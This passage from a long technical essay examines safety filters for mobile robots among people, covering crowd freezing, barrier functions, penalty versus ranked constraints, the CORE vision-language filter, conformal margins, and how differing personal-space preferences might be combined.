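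The planner without a model of cooperation was unsafe in 63 per cent of 126 runs, compared with 19 per cent of 108 runs for the full joint model. A simpler joint model, with cruder predictions of where individuals were heading, was unsafe in 28 per cent of 89 runs, so cooperation mattered more than good individual predictions. The planner without a model of cooperation often failed because it was too evasive and sent the robot creeping along the walls, which the robot could not follow precisely enough. A third planner, which drove straight ahead and changed only its speed, made no progress above 0.55 people per square metre.

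These differences are large, but Trautman, who designed the winning method, also decided when to stop the robot. Above 0.8 people per square metre, nearly every run was unsafe with or without the joint model. Six people who steered the robot remotely completed 85 runs without an emergency stop, though they also found crowds of that density extremely difficult.

One diner stood in front of the robot and moved with it as it turned to look for a way out. People can easily delay a robot that always yields, whether for fun or because they are in a hurry.

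### Does the problem persist?

Robots still freeze in crowds, at least with older planners. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, simulated up to 21 pedestrians in a 3 m by 3 m square. ORCA, a common method in which everyone shares responsibility for avoiding collisions, was very safe but often froze. A policy learned by trial and error froze much less and reached the goal in more than 99 per cent of runs, but about 14 per cent of runs included a collision. *HiCrowd* (2026) reduces freezing by having the robot follow people who are going its way, but the methods it was compared with still froze.

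Factory robots have a similar problem. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) simulated an arm near a person, using recorded human movements. Under a conventional rule that lowers the arm's speed limit as the person comes closer, the arm averaged 15 per cent of its normal speed.

Simulations often leave out negotiation. In *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026), the simulated people avoid each other but never react to the robot. This stops the robot from learning to barge through, but nobody ever makes room for it. ORCA instead assumes that pedestrians will do their share of the avoiding. *TASC* (2026) notes that it fails when they don't, and that real pedestrians can't be relied on to do so. Tests among real people are rarer. In *Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations*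 (2026), people at an outdoor gym often blocked a robot's path, and it turned aside to let them pass.

### A person in the middle of a corridor

Suppose a person stands in the middle of a corridor 2 m wide, and a robot 0.4 m wide has to get past. If the robot passes right against the wall, its centre comes within 0.8 m of the person's centre. If the centres must stay at least 1.2 m apart, the failure set is a disc that extends beyond both walls and splits the safe set into two pieces, one containing the robot and the other its destination. Forward invariance guarantees that the robot stays in its piece, so it can't pass while the person stands there.

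If the person moved 0.4 m to one side, the robot could pass along the opposite wall at exactly 1.2 m. Many people would move if they noticed the robot waiting. The freezing robot problem therefore does not show that 1.2 m is the wrong limit. Trautman's model changes the prediction of what people will do, and a designer could use it with the same failure set. But a guarantee that relied on the person moving would fail whenever they stayed put, and somebody absorbed in a phone call might do that for a long time.

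A planner that treats closeness as a cost can get past without help. Let the robot pay 1 point for every second of travel, plus 4v² points for every second it spends within 1.2 m of the person, where v is its speed in metres per second. If it keeps to the wall, about 1.8 m of its path lies inside this zone, and that stretch costs

(1.8/v)·(1 + 4v²).

The cost is lowest at 0.5 m/s, at 7.2 points. If the person left, the robot could cover the same stretch at 1 m/s for 1.8 points. So it should wait if it expects the person to leave within about five seconds, and otherwise pass slowly at 0.8 m, as a considerate person might well do.

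Now suppose that deliveries are running late and the company raises the penalty for each second from 1 point to 16. The speed with the lowest total penalty rises to 2 m/s, and the robot rushes past at the same distance, although the penalty for closeness hasn't changed. If the penalty for a violation is finite, a large enough reward for arriving will outweigh it, even when the violation is contact. Trautman's ψ has the same weakness because it never falls to zero. Nakamura and colleagues' test with toppling blocks also showed that a penalty may not prevent a violation.

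### Between a limit and a price

*Ranked constraints* remove the possibility of buying a violation. In the corridor, a designer could use four rules in this order:

1. Do not touch anyone.
2. Do not hold up the corridor for more than 20 seconds.
3. Keep 1.2 m from people.
4. Arrive soon.

The robot stops 1.2 m from the person and waits. After 20 seconds, the rule against holding up the corridor takes precedence, so the robot breaks the distance rule as little as possible and passes at 0.8 m. The value of the delivery makes no difference, because arriving ranks below both rules. The designer has to think of the second rule, or the robot will wait for as long as the person stays there.

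*Relaxation with a penalty* lets the filter exceed a limit by an amount s, at a price p for each unit. Let u be the speed at which the robot approaches the boundary and u_nom the speed that the nominal policy wants. The filter then minimises

(u − u_nom)² + p·s, subject to u ≤ αh + s and s ≥ 0.

At the boundary h is zero, so the robot can move further in only if s is positive. If the nominal speed u_nom is 0.5 m/s and p is 0.4, the best choice is s = 0.3, and the robot enters the forbidden zone at 0.3 m/s. At the same nominal speed, if p is 1 or more, s is zero and the robot stays out. At a nominal speed of 2 m/s the threshold is 4, so setting p to 4 keeps out any robot whose nominal speed is capped at 2 m/s, however valuable the delivery.

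With such a high penalty, the filter exceeds a limit only when no command satisfies all of them, as happened with Chen, Sun and Liu's humanoid. A high penalty doesn't help in the corridor, where the robot can satisfy every limit by stopping. When a limit conflicts with the task rather than with another limit, resolving the conflict requires a lower penalty or a different limit.

One such limit is a *gap that shrinks with speed*, such as

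d0 = 0.6 + 0.4v.

At 1.5 m/s the robot has to keep 1.2 m away, but at 0.5 m/s it needs only 0.8 m, so it can slow down and pass. The failure set now consists of combinations of position and speed, but it is still fixed in advance. A filter can enforce it as before, blocking a fast, close pass however large the reward for arriving. This seems the best of these solutions for the corridor, though it would also let a robot creep up behind someone.

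A designer can also put a *hard physical core inside a soft social margin*. Hashimoto (2024), in *Safe Navigation of Mobile Robots in Dense Human Environments*, used a barrier function to prevent collisions, while the planner chose between routes by the score

z = distance to the goal − a·h,

where h grows with the distance from people and a sets how much that distance is worth. Lower scores are better. In the corridor, such a robot could pass at 0.8 m, and in theory no reward would make it touch the person. It could still rush past, unless the core also grew with speed.

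Hashimoto simulated a wheeled robot crossing 15 m among 20 pedestrians. A standard planner reached the goal in 8 of 12 runs and stood still for 16.9 seconds on average in those eight. With a barrier function that took people's movements into account, the robot always arrived and stood still for 3.3 seconds. But on a route round a corner, the standard planner arrived in all six runs, compared with five for the barrier version.

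The core limit held less firmly in practice than in theory. On the straight route, the robot with the better barrier function still ran into somebody about once in three runs, and people walked into it about twice per run. Hashimoto attributes the collisions caused by the robot to differences between its commanded and actual speeds, because the method ignored acceleration limits. A soft margin does help by leaving a crowded robot somewhere to go, as when Safe-SAGE left a trapped robot a place to stand.

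The penalty for coming close to people can also depend on the crowd, much as people accept less personal space in a full lift. Zhang and colleagues penalised their robot during training for entering people's intimate and personal zones, but reduced the penalty as more people surrounded it, so that the combined penalties would not stop the robot from pursuing its goal.

### What pedestrians accept

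These designs all depend on knowing what bothers people. In *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) had 32 volunteers at a Taiwanese university walk towards a 25 kg robot in a hallway 3.2 m wide. Two controllers steered the robot as if pedestrians pushed it away. In one, the push depended on distance, and in the other on *time to collision*, which is the distance divided by the speed at which the robot and pedestrian are approaching each other. In other runs, trained operators steered the robot remotely at a fixed speed, though the volunteers believed it was always autonomous. Each volunteer met each controller five times and the remotely steered robot five times, at one of two speeds. After every pass, they rated their agreement with statements about comfort, smoothness, distance and speed from 1 to 5.

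| How the robot moved | Closest distance, mean (m) | Shortest time to collision, mean (s) | Comfort, median | Smoothness, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller based on distance | 0.73 | 0.58 | 3 | 4 |
| Controller based on time to collision | 0.99 | 1.01 | 4 | 4 |
| Steered remotely at 1.4 m/s | 0.95 | 0.71 | 4 | 5 |
| Steered remotely at 2.8 m/s | 1.02 | 0.53 | 4 | 5 |

A filter with a required gap of 1.2 m would have forbidden the typical pass in every row, yet the median comfort rating was 4 in three of them. Distance still mattered, and the controller that came closest got the lowest comfort ratings, but distance did not fully explain comfort. The robot steered at 1.4 m/s drove faster than the controller based on time to collision and came about as close, yet people found it somewhat more comfortable. Jafari and colleagues think this is because it moved more smoothly, though they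 do not know what makes a movement feel smooth. At 2.8 m/s, a jogging pace, people disliked the speed but still rated the encounter fairly well overall.

The volunteers were 23 to 41 years old and already trusted robots more than most people do, so a frail patient might have given much lower ratings. The steered runs are also a poor standard for good manners, because the researchers fixed the speed to keep the comparison fair. In pilot tests, operators who could choose their speed often slowed down near the pedestrian.

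Time to collision would also be an incomplete limit. When the robot is level with a person in the corridor, the distance between them has momentarily stopped shrinking, so the time to collision is infinite however close they are. The limit would need a minimum distance as well. Smoothness is harder to include because it depends on how the robot has been moving, which a failure set that lists only positions and speeds leaves out.

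Ikeda, Higger and colleagues, in *Overlapping Social Navigation Principles*, tested a convention instead of a distance. They showed 166 people online four videos of a four-legged robot meeting a person in a hallway 1.5 m wide. In one video, the robot kept to the right, walked at 0.5 m/s and pointed its arm where it was going. The other three each changed one of these behaviours, so that the robot walked down the middle, walked at 1.3 m/s or did not point.

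Viewers ranked the robot that did everything right as the best and the one in the middle of the hallway as the worst, and judged that they would feel less safe near the robot in the middle than near the fast one. Breaking a social norm can therefore make people feel unsafe even when the robot moves slowly. But before the test, Ikeda and colleagues had shown the viewers a video of people keeping to the right, which may have drawn attention to the norm. A robot in the middle of a narrow hallway is also heading straight for the other person, so some of the effect may have come from fear of a collision. *Integrating Perceptions* (2025) found that people who felt calmer and found a robot more predictable also felt safer, though the correlation does not show which caused which.

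### Filtered and unfiltered robots

Few studies compare how people feel about a robot with and without a safety filter. In a virtual-reality study, *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) compared steering a robot arm unaided with steering it with both automatic assistance and a safety filter. Participants preferred the second version, trusted it more and felt that it interfered less. Because the assistance and the filter were combined, the filter may not account for all of the difference.

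*Safety with Agency* (2025) describes its study of 83 people in a motor-racing simulator as the first systematic investigation of how human operators interact with safety filters. It compares a filter that makes the smallest necessary correction with one that takes over abruptly and with no filter. *Can I join you?* (2026) showed people videos of groups of robots making room for another robot. One version used predictive control and a barrier filter and the other used neither, so again the versions differed in more than the filter.

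The participants were operators in the first two studies and spectators in the third. None walked past a robot while researchers switched a social limit on and off. That experiment would be fairly easy to run in a hallway like the one in Taiwan, and would directly test whether pedestrians notice or value a verified gap.

### Which norms are limits and which are prices?

A norm is negotiable if a benefit to the robot's owner could excuse a violation. Passing distance often is, at least above some minimum. Few people would mind a robot passing slowly at 0.8 m if the corridor is narrow and a patient is waiting for medicine. The same is true of small detours, moderate speed and probably smoothness. The sceptics are right that a single distance describes such norms badly. But these trades need a minimum standard, preferably one that rises with speed, because otherwise a late delivery could excuse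 any violation.

Other norms behave like limits. A robot should not enter somebody's bedroom without permission just to save time, however urgent its errand. The person in the bedroom can lift the limit by inviting the robot in, but that is consent rather than a trade. There is also a limit on blocking the kerb ramp, but it applies only when somebody needs the ramp. A robot may wait there while the pavement is empty, but no ordinary delivery justifies staying when a wheelchair user approaches.

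The convention of keeping to one side of a corridor saves people from having to negotiate how to pass each other. A robot can usually follow it with almost no extra effort, so a designer can treat it as a limit with exceptions, for example when a trolley blocks that side or the other person has already moved there.

The comparison with human negotiation also has a weakness. When two pedestrians squeeze past each other, both give up some space and both get through. When a robot accepts a 7.2-point penalty for passing closely, the company gets its delivery sooner, but the pedestrian gets nothing in return for the discomfort.

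## What a proof is worth when the limits may be wrong

A limit may be a fixed gap, a gap that shrinks with speed or a ranked list of rules, but the safety filter applies it without checking whether it is right. Suppose a hospital robot must stay 1.2 m from patients, and its makers prove that it always will. A nurse who hears that the robot is "proved safe" could take this to mean any of three things.

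*Enforcement* means the robot stays in the safe set it was given. *Match* means this set is what people meant, so the 1.2 m distance suits the patients, and the robot can tell a patient from a coat stand. *Lasting fit* means the set is still right after the scene changes, for instance when a patient falls asleep or reaches for a cup.

A proof of forward invariance establishes enforcement, provided its assumptions about the robot, its sensors and the people nearby hold. It can't establish match, because the equations don't represent what people meant. The table shows how each kind of method addresses the three claims.

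| Source of the limits | Enforcement | Match | Lasting fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards on physical harm | Proves it, within a bound on how people move | Estimates it from pain and injury data | Assumes it until someone repeats the measurements |
| Written rules | Proves it or checks it at run time | Assumes it, after a search for gaps and contradictions | Assumes it, except for changes that a rule mentions and the robot can detect |
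| People's behaviour | Proves it for an exact barrier function, estimates it for a neural one | Estimates it, assuming that the observer knows people's goals | Assumes it |
| Labelled images | Estimates it by testing | Estimates it from the labels | Assumes that new scenes resemble the recordings |
| Spoken instructions | Estimates it over a short time ahead | Assumes it, unless the robot asks | Assumes it until the user speaks again |
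| General-purpose models | Proves it for the limits that the model proposes | Estimates it on test scenes | Estimates it, if the model looks again often enough |

Better data don't always bring the learned limits closer to the true failure set, because even perfect demonstrations reveal the states that are unsafe for the demonstrator rather than the failure set itself. With latent safety filters, whether the robot will stay within its limits is also only an estimate.

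*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) explains why proofs have got much further with physical harm than with common-sense limits. Physical safety can be defined concisely as avoiding a certain set of physical states. Nobody can list all the common-sense limits, such as not giving a one-year-old a whole blueberry and not leaving a blanket on a heater, and it is hard even to define a state that captures them. The paper concludes that the *safety case* for a general-purpose robot, the documented argument that it is safe enough to use, must rely heavily on evaluation. It recommends that tests continue throughout the robot's working life and count severe failures separately from mild ones.

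### CORE, a filter that writes its own limits

A system called CORE shows how some of the three claims can hold when others fail. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) gave it only general guidance and a prompt explaining how to reason about hazards, with no map or list of limits.

A vision-language model, Gemma 3 27B, identifies the things that matter for safety in an image from the robot's camera and labels each with one of four spatial terms. ON marks a surface, such as a pavement. NEAR marks a solid object that the robot could hit. AROUND adds a buffer around something, such as a person or a wet-floor sign. BETWEEN marks the gap between several objects, such as a row of traffic cones. The model then lists which of these regions are safe and which are unsafe.

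A second network outlines the named objects in the image, and depth-camera readings place the safe and unsafe regions on a floor map of 20 cm squares. Each square counts as safe if at least half of the points recorded in it are safe. The barrier function h is the distance to the edge of the safe area, and the filter requires dh/dt ≥ −0.25h. A robot 1 m from the edge may therefore approach it at no more than 0.25 m/s.

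When the model determines that a person needs a buffer, AROUND widens the person's outline with a brush that the designers set at 50 pixels across. On the real robot's camera, 50 pixels span about 0.27 m at a distance of 3 m and 0.63 m at 7 m. The gap that the robot keeps therefore depends partly on how far away it was when it saw the person, which is irrelevant to how wide a gap is socially acceptable.

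### What CORE got right and wrong

Ravichandran and colleagues ran twelve tasks five times each in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area. In six of the tasks, the nominal controller steered the robot towards a violation, such as driving between cones, passing within a metre of a working forklift, or crossing a kerb instead of using the ramp. The other six were harmless, and the filter was supposed to let the robot carry on.

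| Filter | Harmless tasks completed (%) | Violations prevented (%) | Overall success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct limits supplied in advance | 100 | 96.6 | 98.3 |
| CORE | 96.6 | 93.3 | 95.0 |
| Limits that a language model wrote before seeing the scene | 93.3 | 16.6 | 55.0 |
| Collision avoidance only | 100 | 0 | 50.0 |

All four filters used the same control method, and they enforced every limit that was correct and in the right place. The collision filter worked perfectly but prevented none of the violations. Limits written in advance worked badly when they were generic but very well when written by somebody who knew the site, so the results are not evidence against written rules in general.

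The researchers then tested CORE on Spot, a four-legged robot, in a laboratory with people, desks and hazard signs. It succeeded in 26 of 30 trials. In one of the four failures, the model imposed too strict a limit and blocked a harmless task. In the other three, the software misidentified something or put a limit in the wrong place. Tsai and colleagues point out that none of the failures came from failing to enforce a correct limit. Thirty trials are too few to show that enforcement errors are rare, since a system that made such errors in 5 per cent of trials would still have about a one in five chance of making none in 30. But a proof also supports the claim about enforcement, while nothing comparable supports the model's interpretation of the scene.

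A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a robot has the right limit in 95 per cent of scenes and enforces its limits 99.9 per cent of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, people get the intended protection in

0.95 × 0.999 = 94.9 per cent

of scenes. Perfect enforcement would raise this to 95 per cent, a gain of 0.1 percentage points. Having the right limit in 99 per cent of scenes would raise it to 98.9 per cent. If 2 per cent of the right limits also go out of date before the robot has finished, protection falls to about 93 per cent. In a robot that meets 20 such scenes a day, 94.9 per cent means about one unprotected scene a day, though many of these would pass without incident.

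Enforcement still matters a great deal. If it were 64 per cent, as it was for the soft penalty in the toppling-blocks test, protection in this example would be about 61 per cent. Once a robot has a good filter, though, further effort is better directed at getting the limits right.

### A certificate for the model's eyesight

Beyond enforcement, CORE also guarantees a limit on the probability that the robot will ever enter an unsafe region that the model has missed. Gemma identified the unsafe regions correctly in 85 per cent of 100 test images, and Ravichandran and colleagues cautiously assumed 75 per cent. At its top speed of 0.35 m/s, the robot takes about 11 seconds to cover 4 m, and they assume that the model processes three images in that time. If the model had an independent 25 per cent chance of missing a wet-floor sign in each image, it would miss the sign in all three in about 1.6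 per cent of approaches. After allowing for hazards that are detected late, they certify that at least 90 per cent of journeys will be safe.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that misses are independent. If glare hides a sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next. In the worst case, the model fails every time in a quarter of situations, and the certificate then falls to 75 per cent, as the appendix acknowledges. The main text sets aside a third of the permitted risk for situations that the model can't read, but the calculation in the appendix sets aside none. The calculation also assumes that each examination takes 3 seconds. In the experiments the average was 4.4 seconds, which leaves time for only two complete examinations. Even if misses were independent, both examinations would miss in about 6 per cent of approaches.

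In one simulated run, Gemma 3 listed a bin and a table as obstacles but left out a plainly visible wet-floor sign. It got the same task right in the other four runs. Gemma 3 dates from 2025, and newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes. The certificate would still treat the answers supplied with its test images as correct, so it would estimate only how well a model identifies hazards that somebody has already recognised.

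CORE does less to keep its limits correct as the surroundings change. Its proof assumes that no update to the map will suddenly make the robot's current position unsafe. The map also changes slowly, because each square keeps its old points. If a square has collected 900 safe points before a cleaner puts down a sign, it won't count as unsafe until it has collected more than 900 unsafe ones. The software ignores measurements closer than 3 m, so a person who steps out of a doorway 2 m ahead may not appear on the map. Ravichandran and colleagues leave changing environments to future work.

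### A margin from held-out data

*Conformal risk control* uses data held out from the predictor's training to choose the smallest margin for error that keeps the expected loss below a chosen level. Gonzales and colleagues apply it to a barrier filter that has to predict how people will move.

The barrier condition dh/dt ≥ −αh is the same as b ≥ 0, where b = dh/dt + αh. The robot can't calculate b exactly, because dh/dt depends on the person's next movement, so it uses a prediction b̂. If h is a distance and somebody walks towards the robot 0.5 m/s faster than predicted, b is 0.5 m/s lower than b̂. The filter therefore requires b̂ ≥ λ, where λ is the margin. The loss is the part of the prediction error that the margin does not cover:

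L(λ) = max(0, |b − b̂| − λ).

With n held-out cases, the basic method picks the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + L_max) / (n + 1) ≤ t.

Here t is the chosen level and L_max is the largest possible loss, included to allow for the next case being the worst one. Suppose 90 of 99 held-out cases have errors below 0.2 m/s and the other nine have errors of 0.5 m/s. If L_max is 1 m/s and t is 0.02 m/s, then 9 × (0.5 − λ) + 1 must be at most 2, so λ is about 0.39 m/s. The robot has to approach people 0.39 m/s more slowly than an ordinary barrier filter would allow.

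This controls only the average loss, which can be small even if a few errors are large. If the average loss is at most 0.02, a loss above 0.4 can occur in at most 5 per cent of cases, because more of them would push the average over 0.02. The robot therefore needs another 0.4 m/s of margin for 95 per cent confidence in a single time step, and another 2 m/s for 99 per cent. With the larger margin and α at 2 per second, it would stop about 1.2 m farther away than the required gap.

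Gonzales and colleagues prove that a margin with this second part gives the stated confidence, but the algorithm they list for use during a run applies only λ, which a small neural network estimates from the current situation. They acknowledge that the robot falls short of its 99 per cent target and attribute this to errors in the network.

In 500 simulated runs through crowds, their filter reduced the collision rate to 3.0 per cent, from 38.8 per cent with a plain barrier filter. The robot reached its goal in 84.8 per cent of runs, compared with 31.6 per cent when the margin could not adapt, but it still violated its safety constraint in 53.2 per cent of cases. The collision rate matters most for physical harm, and there the improvement is large. If the required gap is a social norm, the violation rate is the relevant measure, because coming too close is already a failure.

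The guarantee also depends on where the held-out data come from. The basic theory requires *exchangeable* cases, meaning that the next case could just as well have been one of the held-out ones. Successive moments of an encounter are not exchangeable, so Gonzales and colleagues give recent moments more weight and add a term for the remaining mismatch, though they say this term is hard to compute. Their data came from simulated encounters. In the crowd tests, the simulated people followed a model trained on recordings of pedestrians with no robots present. The guarantee applies to encounters like the simulated ones, and real people may treat a robot differently.

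### When people adapt to the robot

Collecting data around the robot itself would help, but only until the robot changes. Suppose nurses at first keep out of a new robot's way. Its makers calibrate the margin on these encounters, find people easy to predict, and let the robot drive less cautiously. The nurses then learn that it always stops, and start to cut in front of it. The robot's behaviour has changed theirs, so the early data no longer describe them.

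Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. They simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, a reaction that the car's predictor ignores. The car allowed for a circle around each predicted position, and the pedestrian was supposed to stay within these circles in 90 per cent of runs. When the car calibrated the radius only once, to about 0.54 m, the share of runs in which the pedestrian stayed within the circles fell to nearly zero. Because the pedestrian was moving away from the car, a broken guarantee did not necessarily mean a collision.

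Their remedy is to collect new data after every change in the car's plan, and to enlarge the radius beforehand by the most that the next change could matter:

new radius = latest measured radius + β × change in plan.

The constant β is the furthest a pedestrian can shift in response to each 1 m/s change in the car's commanded speed. If β is 0.8 m, the latest data give a radius of 0.60 m and the new plan changes the commanded speed by at most 0.1 m/s, the new radius is 0.60 + 0.08 = 0.68 m. With this rule, the simulated car started with a very cautious radius, reduced it to about 0.78 m and met the 90 per cent target throughout. But the method needs a first plan that is already safe and a valid β, which is no easier to justify than the bound on how fast people walk. The car also used 1,000 new runs for each update.

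Calibrating only once can make a robot either too bold or too cautious. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, simulated vehicles that avoid each other. With three vehicles, a single calibration missed the true position in 40.4 per cent of predictions, against a target of 10 per cent. With two vehicles, it missed only 0.3 per cent, against a target of 15 per cent, and the vehicle was so cautious that it sometimes got stuck. Calibrating four times, with 250 runs each time, reduced the misses with three vehicles to 11 per cent, or 7 per cent if the predictor was also retrained. Without retraining, the margins began to drift again when the process continued. The other vehicles in the study followed fixed rules, and real people, such as nurses on a ward, would probably take longer to settle into stable behaviour around a robot.

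### The right limits, and time to obey them

Tsai and colleagues require a protection to stay both valid and viable. A protection is valid if its limits are right and stay right. Viability is a separate requirement because a robot can learn the right limit too late to obey it safely.

Suppose a robot approaches a standing person at 1 m/s and needs 0.5 m to stop. At 1.5 m from the person, with a required gap of 0.1 m, it has plenty of room. If the required gap is then raised to 1.2 m to suit this person, the new limit is valid, but the robot can't meet it, because even with full braking it stops 1.0 m away. It could have complied if the correction had come at 1.7 m. A vision-language model that takes 4.4 seconds to process an image makes such late corrections more likely, and CORE's approach is workable partly because of its low top speed.

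A robot can also lose a valid limit by forgetting. In one of Tsai and colleagues' thought experiments, a robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth, and another task interrupts it while it is rinsing the cloth. Later somebody asks it to wipe a pale chair. The folded cloth looks clean, and the task record may list it as cleaned, but neither is good evidence that the paint is gone. Tsai and colleagues would keep the ban on using the cloth until the robot has checked that same cloth. The same principle would suit social limits. A patient's permission to come closer should end when the patient falls asleep, even if nobody tells the robot.

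Viability also requires the fallback to be safe. CORE's filter always has a command available because the robot is allowed to stop. Stopping is safe beside a row of cones, but not on a kerb ramp or when carrying a full cup of hot water. Tsai and colleagues count it as a success for the protection when the robot abandons a task without causing harm.

### Where to look after a failure

Defenders of verification can accept all this and still value a conditional proof, because it narrows the search for the cause when something goes wrong. If the robot's records show that h became negative, an engineer should check the brakes, the sensors and the assumed bound on people's movements. If h stayed positive and somebody still got hurt or upset, the likely causes are a wrong or outdated limit, or a sensor that missed something. With a verified filter, the Pittsburgh records would probably have pointed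 to a failure set that omitted blocking the ramp. The engineers could then have added it without changing the rest of the controller.

CORE's trials support this reply. The filter enforced every correct boundary, so the researchers could trace three of the four failures on the real robot to errors in identifying and locating things, and one to the model's judgement. Better depth sensing may therefore help more than a more capable model. Learned filters make failures harder to diagnose. When Nakamura and colleagues' latent filter failed with stiffer bags of sweets, no proof ruled out any of its learned parts as the cause.

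The diagnosis requires someone who knows what the right limit was, as Ravichandran and colleagues did because they had designed the tasks. When a robot on a pavement breaks an unstated norm, its records look normal, and nobody examines them until someone complains. Separate checks can also fail together. Tsai and colleagues point out that a planner, a monitor and a controller may each work as designed while all three rely on the same outdated picture of the scene.

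They propose that any claim of assurance should name the outcome it protects, the evidence and assumptions behind it, who may change or bypass the protection, and what recovery remains possible. For the hospital robot, the claim might be that it keeps 1.2 m from everyone its camera recognises as a patient, provided that the floor is dry and nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s. It might also state that only the ward manager may change the distance, and that the robot can stop at any time without spilling what it carries. This sounds less impressive than "proved safe", but a nurse could notice when one of the conditions no longer holds.

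## Whose limits count when people differ

Only the ward manager, who is not a patient, may change the distance the hospital robot keeps from patients. The hospital is the robot's *owner*, the nurse who sends it on errands is its *user*, the patient who receives the medicine is the *person being helped*, and a visitor who meets it in the corridor is a *bystander*. The hospital chose the robot, the nurse took a job that involves it, and somebody may have asked the patient, but the visitor has agreed to nothing, and visitors are rarely asked.

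Even a customer can end up close to a robot without agreeing to it. Mitchell Breidinger of Chicago says in a lawsuit that he ordered groceries through a delivery app and never chose robot delivery. He then had to stand close to a Coco robot to enter a code, as La Nación reported in *Delivery Robots Accused Of Scanning Customers' Faces, Sharing Biometric Data*.

If everyone wanted the same distance, it would hardly matter who chose it.

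### How much people differ

The largest comparison concerns distances between people. In *Preferred Interpersonal Distances*, Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues (2017) showed 8,943 people in 42 countries a drawing of two figures at either end of a 220 cm scale. Participants imagined being one figure and marked how close the other could come for a comfortable conversation. The average was 135 cm for a stranger, 92 cm for an acquaintance and 32 cm for someone they were close to.

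Sex and age made little difference. Women wanted strangers about 4 cm further away than men did, and people 50 years older wanted acquaintances about 4 cm further away. Climate had a larger effect. Where the average temperature was 20 degrees higher, people accepted strangers about 16 cm closer but wanted about 25 cm more distance from people with whom they had a close relationship.

A single number for each country would miss how preferred distance changes with familiarity. Romanians wanted the most distance from strangers but were among those who stood closest to people they knew well, according to MinnPost's *How we define 'personal space' varies from person to person* (2017). Romania's ranking is shaky, because its sample had 56 people, 48 of them women.

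Some differences between people have causes that a camera can't detect. People who reported more maltreatment in childhood preferred larger distances from both strangers and friends in every country studied, according to PsyPost's *People with a history of child maltreatment prefer larger social distances*. They shouldn't have to explain that history to a robot or to the company that runs it.

Preferences also change over time. Zager Kocjan, Zupančič and colleagues (2024) compared two international surveys with nearly 14,000 cases in total, one from two years before the COVID-19 pandemic and one from mid-2021. Preferred distances had grown by 54 per cent. A gap of 0.9 m that was right before a change of that size would be about half a metre too small after it.

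All these figures describe the distance people say they want from other people, and Sorokowska and colleagues caution that real behaviour may differ. Comfortable distances also differ between conversation and passing. Jafari and colleagues' volunteers in Taiwan were fairly comfortable with a robot that passed at about 1 m.

There is much less evidence about robots. *Integrating Perceptions*, citing work by Rossi and colleagues on personality and activity, suggests that people may want a delivery robot to stay further away than a care robot. If so, the required gap would depend on the robot's job as well as the person.

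### A safety index with a personal factor

*Integrating Perceptions*, from July 2025, tries to capture such differences in one number, ρ. For a robot that is approaching someone, its safety index is

S = [(d − d_stop − 0.46) / (3.7 − 0.46)]^ρ,

cut off at 0 and 1. Here d is the distance to the person in metres and d_stop is the distance the robot needs to stop. The constants are the edges of Hall's intimate and social zones. If the robot is 1.5 m away and needs 0.3 m to stop, the bracket comes to 0.23. With ρ = 1, the index is also 0.23. For a relaxed person with ρ = 0.3 it rises to 0.64, and for a nervous one with ρ = 2 it falls to 0.05.

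The researchers estimated ρ for 61 students in a simulated medical evacuation. Thirty-one played casualties, and a robot drove an 11 m route to fetch them and carried them to an "ambulance". The other 30 stood beside the route as bystanders. Each student took part in six runs: two at 0.3 m/s, two at 0.75 m/s, and two at 0.5 m/s in which an operator secretly steered the robot.

Bystanders felt safer than the casualties waiting for the robot, rating their overall safety at 5.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.2 for casualties. The fitted index averaged 0.94 for bystanders and 0.85 for casualties, a medium effect (r = 0.36).

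The average ρ was 0.97 for bystanders and only 0.29 for casualties, which seems to contradict the ratings, because the paper interprets a low ρ as a sign that someone is comfortable with a robot nearby. This is probably because ρ measures how safe people feel compared with what the distance alone would predict. The robot drove right up to the casualties, so the formula predicted a very low rating, but they gave a middling one. A designer who let the robot come closer to casualties because of their low ρ could make the less comfortable group even less comfortable.

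The results on familiarity are just as hard to interpret. Between the first and second runs of each type, the casualties' index fell from 0.88 to 0.83, and the paper concludes that repeated exposure made them feel less safe. But their own ratings of the robot's movements rose from 3.6 to 4.1 out of 5. The bystanders' ratings hardly changed.

The index values fell into four clusters for casualties and five for bystanders, which suggests that a robot could offer a few profiles instead of a separate setting for each person, but several clusters contained only two to four people. The robot used ρ = 1 throughout, and the researchers estimated each person's value afterwards, so the study does not show whether adapting to these values would make anyone feel safer.

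The bystanders in this experiment were volunteers whom the researchers had briefed. Someone pushing a pram who meets a robot without a briefing may feel quite differently.

### Three housemates and one robot

Suppose three housemates share a robot. Ana wants it to stay at least 0.5 m away, Ben 0.9 m and Chloe 1.5 m. The table compares three rules. The floor area is the total area of the circles the robot must stay out of when all three stand well apart.

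| Rule | How much too close the robot may come to Chloe | Floor closed to the robot (m²) | What the robot must recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest value, 1.5 m for everyone | 0 m | 21.2 | That someone is a person |
| Median, 0.9 m for everyone | 0.6 m | 7.6 | That someone is a person |
| A separate gap for each | 0 m, if it recognises Chloe | 10.4 | Which person it is |

With the *strictest value*, the robot never comes too close to anybody, but 21 m² is larger than many living rooms. The robot also can't hand Ana a cup of tea, which she would like it to do. This rule gives every housemate a veto, so it needs an upper limit. If Chloe asked for 4 m, the robot could hardly leave its charging station.

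The *median* is what the housemates would choose by voting, because 0.9 m beats any other distance by two votes to one. Chloe loses every vote, however good her reasons are. If she wanted 3 m instead of 1.5 m, the median would stay the same, while the average would rise from 0.97 to 1.47 m. But averaging rewards people for exaggerating.

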